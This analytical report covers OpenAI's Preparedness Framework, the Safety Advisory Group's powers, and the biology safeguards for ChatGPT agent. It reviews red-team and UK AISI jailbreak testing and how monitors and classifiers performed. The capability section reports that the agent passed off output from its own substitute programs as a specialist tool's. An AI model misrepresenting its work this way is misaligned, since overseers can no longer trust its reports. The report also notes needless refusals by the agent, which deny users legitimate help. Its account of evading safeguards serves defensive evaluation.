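# OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the Safeguards for Models Treated as High in Biology

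## Who decides under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework

OpenAI tests its most capable new models for a small number of dangerous abilities before releasing them, under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It first issued the framework in December 2023 and published a second version on 15 April 2025. One danger the framework covers is that a model might help a person with little training make a biological weapon. Under the second version, OpenAI may release a model with that ability only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), judges whether the safeguards meet that standard. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model.

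The SAG first made that judgment in biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. OpenAI reported in the system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, that the group had found the safeguards sufficient. In August the group reached the same finding for the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, according to OpenAI's card for that release. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that either model could give a novice meaningful help towards severe biological harm, but it chose to apply the safeguards anyway. How far such a finding can be trusted depends on what the group had to establish and who could overrule it.

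### Severe harm and the two thresholds in biology

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set the bar this high because it handles many smaller harms through its other safety work and wanted the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size. A poisoning that killed a dozen people would be a disaster and would breach OpenAI's usage rules, but it would not count as severe harm under the framework.

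OpenAI tracks a capability under the framework if it can measure the capability and identify a plausible way for it to cause severe harm. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria: biology and chemistry (a single category), cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the first, OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons but prioritizes biological tests, because biological threats could do more damage. It uses the results of those tests as a proxy for the whole category.

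Each tracked area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it can give "novice" actors meaningful counterfactual assistance that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the person could have had from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so the baseline includes search engines and textbooks but not later chatbots. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background who is not an expert. Because the threats are already known, the danger at this level is that more people become able to do what a few can do already, and OpenAI accordingly describes the risk as more likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups.

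A model is Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control reserves for the deadliest and most transmissible ones. It is also Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. OpenAI estimates that such a model could cause millions of deaths, and that society would have few defences.

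For a High model in biology, OpenAI requires security controls during development, chiefly against theft of the model, and safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be in 2025, so its policy was to halt further development until it had.

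OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical model in any area. That is still true in biology but not in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. The thresholds were still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the same definitions to Astra and placed earlier models at High in cybersecurity. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union. But in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

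### From test scores to a recommendation

The process applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risks. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that substantially extends what its systems can do (even one for internal use only), and any update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability. An old model can also re-enter the process if the conditions of its release change, for instance if OpenAI lets customers retrain it or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If it is unclear whether the framework applies, the SAG decides.

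OpenAI first runs every covered model through "scalable evaluations," automated tests that approximate the dangerous ability. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have that ability at a dangerous level. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software, since a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of it. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of models after release.

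Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, along with any context needed to interpret them, and send it to the SAG. The group can determine that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards. If the scores stayed under their indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. It can instead ask for a "deep dive", a slower and more expensive inquiry such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside evaluator.

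Test scores alone do not settle the determination. The SAG uses what OpenAI calls holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can therefore recommend treating a model as High when no test has proved that it is, as it did with both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. It could also decide that a model had not reached High even though it exceeded an indicative threshold.

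Staff start work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal determination. They first list the plausible ways the harm could occur in the planned release, then match each with safeguards that exist or that OpenAI should build. For every safeguard, they choose a measure of how well it works and a threshold for that measure. For example, a user might reword a dangerous request until the model answers it. The safeguard might be a second model that reads each exchange, the measure might be its recall (the share of dangerous exchanges it catches), and the threshold would be the lowest recall OpenAI would accept.

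The results go into a Safeguards Report. According to OpenAI, the report should contain:

- the ways in which severe harm could come about in this release, each matched to the safeguards and security controls that address it
- details of how effective those safeguards are
- an assessment of the residual risk, meaning the risk of severe harm that remains with the safeguards in place
- any notable limitations in the information

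The SAG uses both reports to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. It considers how capable the model is, based on the Capabilities Report, and what risks follow from that capability under OpenAI's threat model, with advice from internal or external experts where needed. It also considers the safeguards and their effectiveness, along with the baseline risk from other companies. To assess that baseline, it looks at other developers' models that have crossed the same threshold and any public evidence of how those developers protect them.

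The group then has three options. If it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, it recommends release. If it is unsure, it can ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger or additional safeguards, or different conditions of release, that would make them sufficient. The options do not include recommending against release outright. OpenAI says the group will try to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

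OpenAI expected that it could reuse many safeguards, and that most releases would need few new ones and little new stress-testing. This is efficient, but it also makes the first Safeguards Report in an area unusually important, because later judgments build on it. OpenAI committed to reviewing its safeguards again if it found reasonable evidence that they were not working as expected.

### What counts as enough

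OpenAI gave figures for the size of a severe harm, but no number for how unlikely that harm must be for safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Each safeguard gets its own threshold, but the framework has no rule for combining the results. Even if every safeguard passed its own test, the SAG would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied version 2, OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. It added a procedure and a list of evidence to collect, but no numerical definition.

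Leaving out a numerical probability has some merit, because nobody has a good record of how often people misuse AI models to make biological weapons, and a number could make a guess look precise. But without one, two careful groups could read the same Safeguards Report and reach opposite conclusions while both following the rule. A reader who learns only that the SAG was satisfied also cannot tell whether it was a close call.

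The framework gives more structure to the arguments that can support a finding. OpenAI can rely on three kinds of claim about its safeguards against malicious users, and at least one of them has to adequately address every plausible known route to severe harm.

Robustness is the claim that users cannot get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI might train the model to refuse, remove risky knowledge from its training data, or harden it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. To check the claim, it might measure how much effort expert attackers need for each successful attack, count the jailbreaks found in earlier releases, or pay outsiders to find new ones.

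If the model does help with misuse, OpenAI can fall back on the claim of usage monitoring. Automated and human monitors must stop or catch the user before the misuse reaches an unacceptable scale, so speed matters as much as accuracy. OpenAI suggests measuring how well detectors find harmful exchanges, how quickly reviewers act on them and how long it takes to fix a known jailbreak. It also suggests testing how many accounts an attacker can open undetected, since a ban achieves little if the user can register again.

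Trust-based access rests on the claim that the people given access to a model will not use it in a way that threatens severe harm. Identity checks, established customer relationships and special conditions for more powerful versions could all support this claim, as could a release that begins with a small group and widens gradually. This approach suits a programme for vetted biodefence laboratories. It can do much less for a product open to the general public, and the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 relied mainly on robustness and on enforcement against offending accounts.

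OpenAI warns against reading these illustrative examples as a definitive checklist, so a particular launch may have fewer safeguards or different ones. The word "known" limits the standard, because no team can map a safeguard onto an attack that nobody has thought of. The assessment of residual risk has to account for such attacks, and it is the part of the Safeguards Report that depends most on judgment. A separate set of claims covers models that might cause harm on their own initiative, but the safeguards OpenAI requires for a High model in biology concern misuse by people.

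### The group, OpenAI's leadership and the board

Appendix B of the framework sets out who holds which powers. It defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them for continuity. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs to make, so if members disagree about whether a set of safeguards is sufficient, the chair decides the group's view. The appendix doesn't fix the number of members or require a vote.

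The SAG and the head of OpenAI's safety organization oversee the framework's design and operation. For each covered release, the SAG reviews the reports, assesses the model's capability and the risk that remains after safeguards, and sends leadership a recommendation with its reasons. It also advises on investments that future models will require. The group approves the threat models, so it helps define the risk as well as judge whether OpenAI has reduced it enough. It can seek independent opinions on the evidence, for example from specialists in biological risk, but is not required to.

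Leadership makes all the final decisions, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the residual risk that the SAG estimates. OpenAI describes these decisions as "informed by" the group's recommendations, but nothing in the appendix obliges leadership to follow them. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot delay a launch by withholding its opinion. If a severe risk develops suddenly, the group can use a fast track to handle a report urgently while its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

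The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises one executive, who selects its members, funds the safeguards, and approves or rejects its advice. This makes a single person accountable for the outcome, but it also means that a favourable SAG finding comes from insiders whose appointments are reviewed every year by the executive who will act on it. OpenAI has some internal checks. It undertakes to document the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive, and can report suspected violations through a formal procedure.

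Only the board can reverse leadership's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can observe the process, review decisions and require reports. Appendix B does not make the committee's approval a condition of release, so a launch goes ahead on leadership's decision unless the board steps in.

The committee is more independent of management than the SAG, and has been since before version 2. Fortune (2024) reported in September 2024 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee when the company reorganized it under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee, which until then could only make recommendations, gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. A year later, Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel that could halt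 the release of a system it found unsafe, a more direct power than the right of review in Appendix B. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent. When the researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee, the foundation stated that its oversight of safety and security covered all of OpenAI, including OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company.

### When another developer lowers the bar

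OpenAI does not control what its competitors release. If another company put out a model with High or Critical capability and weak safeguards, a person whom ChatGPT had refused could go there for help. OpenAI argues that such a release could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. The framework therefore has a marginal-risk clause, under which OpenAI may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that the other release has happened. Then it must meet three conditions:

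1. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It acknowledges publicly that it is making the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI included the third condition to avoid what it calls a race to the bottom on safety. The condition stops OpenAI from matching or undercutting the weaker company's safeguards. But "more protective than" is a relative standard, so the minimum can fall with the safeguards of the least careful developer whose model qualifies. The first condition should hold OpenAI back, though it becomes easier to satisfy as a competitor's model spreads, because each further source of the same help then adds less to the total risk. Public acknowledgment is the condition an outsider could most easily check.

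The SAG can also consider competitors' models in its ordinary judgment, where baseline risk is one of the four grounds and no announcement is required. OpenAI does not explain how much weight the group may give to baseline risk before it is in effect using the marginal-risk clause. A competitor's release can change the protection required for an OpenAI model but not its High classification, because the capability threshold is defined relative to the tools available in 2021.

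### What changed from the 2023 beta

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) labelled a beta, graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. Each model received two grades in each area, one before safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and one after ("post-mitigation"). OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation grade was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that grade was high or lower. A model with dangerous abilities could still be released if safeguards lowered its grade enough. OpenAI gave restricting access to trusted users as an example of such a safeguard.

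To find the post-mitigation grade, OpenAI planned to rerun the same capability evaluations on the model with its safeguards in place. In the change log to version 2, OpenAI called this approach flawed and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. The log gives little explanation, but the approach has a clear weakness. A model that refuses the questions in a biology test will get a low score, which shows only that it refuses those questions as worded. The score does not show how the model would respond to a person who spent weeks rewording them, or whether anyone would notice and close the account. In the beta, OpenAI also promised to look for the worst known case on the safeguarded model, but a capability test is still a poor way to measure how well a monitoring team works.

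The change removed a clear threshold for release. Under the old "medium or below" rule, a reader with the two grades could check whether a release complied, although the rule was crude and OpenAI itself described its risk levels as speculative. The new standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, rests on better evidence but is harder to check from outside the company.

The definitions in biology moved too.

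| Level | 2023 beta | 2025 version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives people with basic training meaningfully better help to create a threat | The model gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat |
| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or enables anyone at all to create a known one, or can complete the whole process without human intervention | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention |

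Version 2 dropped two triggers from the 2023 version. Under the 2023 version, a model that helped an expert create a new but fairly weak threat would have been rated High, because OpenAI reasoned that this would be an early sign of worse to come. Under version 2, a novel threat counts only if it is highly dangerous, in which case the model is rated Critical. The 2023 version also rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone, trained or not, to create a known threat. Version 2 has no separate threshold for people with no training, so a model that helped them would be rated High unless it met one of the two remaining Critical tests.

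The chain of command changed less. The beta already had a SAG appointed by leadership, a chair who made the group's final decisions, a chief executive who made the final decision on release, and a board that could overrule that decision. The "filibuster" sentence is in both versions. Version 2 omits the 2023 provision that leadership consult the board on appointments to the SAG. The 2023 version also provided for the board to receive documentation, including a monthly report, without having to ask for it. Under version 2, the Safety and Security Committee has visibility into the process and can require reports as necessary.

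The beta also included safety drills, recommended at least once a year, to rehearse OpenAI's response to a fast-moving emergency. In 2025 OpenAI gave these lower priority in favour of continuous red-teaming of its safeguards. It also loosened its commitments on outside scrutiny. In 2023 it said that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations and the corresponding safeguards, at intervals set by the SAG. In version 2 it says it will bring in third parties to test capabilities or safeguards if it decides a release warrants this and suitable testers are available.

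## ChatGPT agent: the High classification and the tests of its safeguards

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It runs on a model from the same family as o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April. It combines two earlier products: Operator, which uses a web browser much as a person would, and deep research, which reads many sources and writes a report on them. The agent can also run code and read a user's files on services such as Google Drive.

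A month before the classification, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach High. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected some of o3's successors to reach that level. OpenAI rated o3 below High but had already fitted it with early versions of the new safeguards, and it used what it learned to improve its automated detectors and human review. The SAG was therefore judging safeguards that OpenAI had already partly tested in public use.

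### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company's previous models were "already on the cusp" of High and that the agent was a little better. OpenAI believed that such gains, though each might look minor, could together take a model across the threshold. On the SAG's recommendation, it therefore applied the High safeguards without waiting for definitive evidence.

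This reasoning guards against the mistake of comparing each new model only with the one before. Reviewers who did that might never see a jump large enough to worry them, even though a long run of small steps could take a company from a harmless model to a dangerous one. Also, if OpenAI applied the safeguards too early, some biologists would get unhelpful answers, whereas applying them too late might contribute to a mass killing.

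Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision. He could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but he thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*). He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skill. An unprotected agent could narrow the gap in knowledge.

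Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described High as a label for any model that could significantly lower the barriers to misuse before safety controls are applied, "even if risk isn't certain". That is a slightly lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's, under which a model is High if it *can* give a novice meaningful help. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted part of Gu's statement in *GPT Agent is standing by*, endorsed the High classification because he thought a company should adopt such safeguards when it might need them, rather than wait for proof that it does.

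The weak point is OpenAI's decision to treat the agent as High but not the earlier models. If those models were on the cusp of High, it is hard to see what made them safe enough to leave below it. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, makes this objection, noting that o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties and that OpenAI had never explained why this did not amount to meaningful help. Because o3 had early safeguards, the gap in protection between it and the agent was smaller than their classifications suggest. But OpenAI justified the release of o3 by its limited ability, whereas its case for the agent rested, for the first time, on the safeguards.

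### What the model could do

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, supplied the most direct evidence of a gain in capability. Eight members of its AI group used a "helpful-only" version of the agent, trained not to refuse requests. They judged it roughly as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those that depend on finding and combining many sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

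The clearest quantitative result comes from World-Class Biology, a very difficult benchmark that SecureBio built from the work of highly experienced biologists. SecureBio picked ten of its questions that require a thorough literature search and that o3 usually gets wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. This suggests that the agent is better, but the evidence is weak because choosing questions that o3 usually failed biases the comparison against o3. Even with o3's 15% chance of success on every question, the agent would have scored four or more about one time in twenty.

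SecureBio's other results were mixed. Like o3, the agent answered the ten easier questions in a set of 25 from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and failed the 15 hard ones. A change to the product during testing disrupted the tests on two other benchmarks. The agent began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of a long chain of searches, and it scored below o3. In simulated tasks, it completed a routine DNA design exercise almost perfectly and partly succeeded at a task about acquiring a pathogen, getting past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. When it could not install a specialist design tool, it wrote substitute programs and passed off their output as the tool's.

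Two of SecureBio's virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience, also spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models and could handle several linked requests at once, from background knowledge to practical advice. They thought this made the path to harm clearer.

OpenAI separately invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent for three to five hours each. On knowledge tasks, they rated it on average as equal to a subject-matter expert. It did worse when it had to operate tools, partly because of technical faults. Success across the tasks they tried averaged about 7.7 on a scale of one to ten.

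These experts expected the model to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields with laboratory experience the most. A less experienced user, such as an undergraduate with some biology, would still need practical skill and judgment, and the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. Because the High threshold concerns novices, this is a good reason for OpenAI not to have said that the model had crossed it. But the experts thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice.

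OpenAI's own benchmarks showed little or no advance over o3:

| Test | Design | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers on five stages of creating and using a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with browsing |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 unpublished questions that include images | No better than earlier models, though every model beat the average human score of 40% |
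| Laboratory protocols | 108 open-ended questions about errors in published procedures | The best score of any model, but below the median of 19 PhD scientists (42%) and their consensus (54%) |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | Above the 80th-percentile PhD score (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |

Browsing makes some of these scores hard to interpret, because an agent that finds an answer online has not shown that it could have worked out the answer itself. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3 on the protocol questions, but lowered the figure after removing more of this contamination.

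OpenAI hired Signature Science, a company with expertise in national security and the life sciences, to test the model against Critical, the threshold above High, by seeing whether it could help design a novel threat. The company's specialists rated none of the conversations as Critical. The model summarized published work well but added little to what was already available.

None of this measures what a novice could achieve with the model's help, which is what the threshold describes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) explains that benchmarks do not show whether a novice can get expert knowledge from a model or apply it through a long, complicated task. Studies of people working in a laboratory were rare, and they were short or had at most ten participants. OpenAI's quiz-based study of novices, which is part of its argument about the remaining risk,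 did not involve laboratory work.

Later evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes it more likely that the danger OpenAI was guarding against was real. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that non-experts who used leading models to write a virology laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. The institute also found that novices with a model's help could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These results cover several models and are not specific to ChatGPT agent.

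### How OpenAI expected someone to misuse it

A threat model describes who might use a system to cause harm and the steps they would take. OpenAI developed this one with outside specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, and focused on plausible scenarios that led to serious harm and in which AI played a central part.

The threat model has two main pathways. In the first, the model helps a novice acquire or create a known biological threat and use it, the danger that defines High. In the second, it helps an expert create, modify or use a known threat. The framework has no threshold for the second kind of help, but it concerned the specialists enough that OpenAI decided to safeguard against it before launch.

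OpenAI then mapped the stages by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon, including dozens of methods an attacker might use. It called a step critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay the attacker, different kinds of attackers commonly had to take it, and AI would be central to completing it. OpenAI could then see where withholding help would do the most good. It also looked at how people might get around the safeguards at those steps, for instance by spreading their requests over several accounts.

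OpenAI estimated that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. By that estimate, a single leaked answer would rarely be enough, and the main danger was a universal jailbreak, one method that defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests. A long campaign would also give OpenAI time to notice the user and close the account.

The estimate may become outdated. OpenAI's seven experts thought the agent could compress days of research into minutes, and SecureBio's virologists found that it could handle several linked tasks in one exchange. If a model gets more done per conversation, an attacker needs fewer conversations, and OpenAI gets fewer chances to catch the attacker. OpenAI said it would revisit its assumptions if conditions changed, such as more hostile relations between states, unexpectedly capable public models, or changes in the services that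 make DNA or run experiments for customers. In June it had conceded that its capability assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people make biological weapons.

### Sorting biology into three kinds

Most questions about biology are harmless, and many of the risky ones come from scientists with good reasons to ask. OpenAI therefore wrote a taxonomy, a set of categories that its models could use to decide what to show. Its main parts are:

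- **Biological weaponization:** help with steps that belong to weapons work and are unlikely to have any legitimate use
- **High-risk dual use:** help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow, stabilize or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine or a treatment
- **Low-risk dual use:** general explanations that would not directly equip anyone to do laboratory or computational work of that kind

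The middle category is the difficult one because it contains much ordinary medical research. OpenAI chose to withhold the details from the general public and planned a trusted access programme for vetted users in fields such as biodefence. Those users would get detailed answers on dual-use topics but no help with weaponization.

OpenAI used the same taxonomy to train the model, build the monitors around it and select accounts for human review. That keeps the system consistent, but a mistake in the taxonomy would affect every layer. If OpenAI had put a dangerous subject in the low-risk category, the model would have learned to answer questions about it and the monitor would have let the answers through.

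### The layers of protection

As the first layer of safeguards, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse every request for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The agent could still answer many dual-use questions in general terms.

Two automated systems screen ChatGPT agent's traffic. A fast topical classifier checks whether a piece of content concerns biology. If it does, the classifier passes it to the reasoning monitor, a slower model that determines which part of the taxonomy the response falls into and whether the user may see it. The slower model therefore has to examine only the small part of the traffic that might be dangerous, but it never examines content that the topical classifier misclassifies as another subject.

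Both systems cover all of the agent's traffic, scanning the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. A user who got past the model's refusal might still trigger a monitor when the agent ran a search or tried to display the result.

If a dangerous answer reaches the user, OpenAI relies on enforcement. Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, scan conversations for signs that someone is trying to create one. OpenAI bans offenders, tries to stop them from returning under new accounts, and may report extreme cases to the police. It understandably gave no details of how it recognizes banned users who return, but this leaves an important part of the system untested in public.

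After release, a rapid remediation team looks for jailbreaks in ChatGPT's traffic, on social media and through a reward programme. It confirms that a jailbreak works and that the monitors missed it, then patches the gap or has the model retrained. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer ten safety questions from a fresh conversation, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several different prompts. Testing under the programme began on 29 July, 12 days after the launch, so its results could not have informed the SAG's finding.

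OpenAI also cited its security controls, because someone who stole a helpful-only version of the model could bypass every other safeguard. The system card describes these controls only in general terms, such as access controls and monitoring. The AI Lab Watch post criticized the card for not making clear whether OpenAI believed it had met its own High standard for security.

### How each layer performed alone

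OpenAI tested the model's training, the classifier and the monitor separately:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Difficult prompts from red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 0.879 of responses safe (o4-mini: 0.779) |
| Model training | Prompts resembling real traffic, filtered to keep mainly dangerous or borderline ones | 0.969 of responses safe (o4-mini: 0.905) |
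| Topical classifier | A sample representing ordinary traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Earlier jailbreaks and borderline cases, labelled by biologists | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

A response counted as safe if it was a refusal or was too general to help an attacker. On the red teamers' prompts, which were the hardest, the agent gave an unsafe response 12.1% of the time, compared with 22.1% for o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI did not treat as High. OpenAI presented the agent's remaining unsafe responses as cases that its other safeguards had to handle.

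OpenAI chose a setting for the topical classifier that would give at least 0.95 recall, so the figure of 0.960 reflects how cautious OpenAI decided to be as well as how good the classifier is. About a quarter of the content it flagged had nothing to do with biology, but these false alarms do little harm because they only send the content on to the monitor. A bigger limitation is that the labels were synthetic, which normally means that software assigned them rather than people, and that the sample represented everyday use. An attacker could disguise the subject of a request, which would make it harder to classify.

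OpenAI also gave the monitor a much harder test, which included jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version and cases near the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The monitor missed about one dangerous item in six, and about one in three of its alarms was false. OpenAI accepted the false alarms, which block legitimate users, to catch more of the dangerous material.

Heidecke had told Axios in June that 99% would not be sufficient for this kind of detection and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". None of the three automated layers came close to that alone. However, Heidecke was describing a complete system, in which human reviewers quickly catch what the automated detectors miss. Meeting his standard therefore depends heavily on how the layers work together.

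OpenAI did not give the number of prompts in any of these test sets, so it is hard to say how precise the results are or whether a difference of a few percentage points is meaningful.

### What happened when people attacked the system

The individual scores come from fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also brought in red teamers, because people who can watch a system respond and change their approach better approximate a determined attacker.

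OpenAI recruited 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety, all of whom had tested its earlier models. They used a version of the agent that had its training and early forms of the monitors, and tried to score as high as possible on rubrics drawn from the threat model. Each submission could contain several conversations, so OpenAI could assess what someone might assemble from answers that looked harmless individually.

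The red teamers made 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe. They flagged the other 69 as probably safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had been needlessly cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem behind each one or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

The safeguards' failure rate can't be calculated from these figures (16 out of 179, or about 9%), because people submitted only the results they thought worth reporting and OpenAI did not say how many attempts they made. OpenAI also did not publish the threshold or say how many of the 16 it resolved by deciding that the content was allowed. The exercise showed that skilled people could get past the early version, and OpenAI learned how before the public did.

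FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some but not all of the defences. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. But it warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, which could become a single point of failure. FAR.AI still thought it better to monitor the reasoning than the final answer alone, because the reasoning can reveal a user's real intent.

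UK AISI ran the most thorough test. OpenAI also gave early access to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body with a similar role, but the system card reports detailed findings only from UK AISI. The institute began in May by testing o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks by the institute and patches by OpenAI, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

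The institute had considerable advantages over a real attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists them: prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal policy, and the monitors' written reasoning, which helped the testers see why an attack had failed. OpenAI also turned off some of the protections during testing, including the system that bans accounts. These conditions made faults easier to find, so the results do not show that an outsider could have found the same ones in a reasonable time.

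OpenAI patched all seven attacks, but when it published the system card, it had not yet given UK AISI the updated system for further testing. The SAG could therefore see that OpenAI had fixed the known attacks, though nothing in the public account indicates that the people who found them had confirmed the fixes or looked for new attacks on the finished product. The AI Lab Watch post makes the related point that once OpenAI has fixed what the testers found, nobody outside the company knows how hard it would be to find the next vulnerability.

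The work with UK AISI continued through August and the release of GPT-5, by which time it had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned problems in the product's configuration that allowed harmful content to enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Because this content never reached the classifiers, improving them would not have helped.

OpenAI reported that the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many moderation flags while developing one. With account bans on, a real attacker would probably have lost access before finishing. This is better evidence for the safeguards than anything in the July system card, but the SAG did not have all of it when it made its finding on the agent.

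OpenAI also tested enforcement by sending two days of red teamers' traffic through its normal review process. The system queued every red teamer active in those two days for high-risk human review, and staff then banned the accounts. This shows that the process could catch people who openly and repeatedly sought dangerous material. The test was easier because red teamers have no reason to hide. A real attacker might ask a few questions a week from several accounts and mix them with ordinary work. OpenAI did not report how many accounts were involved, how long the bans took, or whether anyone tried to come back.

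### What the numbers would mean together

Combining the scores into one figure for the whole system means assuming that the layers fail independently, so that a prompt that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose that this holds, and that users send 1,000 prompts as difficult as the red teamers' set.

The model gives an unsafe response to 121 of the prompts. The topical classifier recognizes about 116 of these as biology and misses five. Of the 116, the reasoning monitor blocks about 97 and lets 19 through. In all, 24 unsafe responses reach the user:

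0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%

For prompts like those in the production-based set, where the model's own failure rate was only 3.1%, the same calculation gives about 0.6%.

These are useful illustrations of why OpenAI stacked its safeguards, but not estimates of how often the real system failed, because the three scores come from different material. Multiplying them properly would require knowing how often the classifier and monitor catch the responses that the model should have withheld but didn't. OpenAI instead tested the classifier on ordinary conversations and the monitor on a special collection of hard cases.

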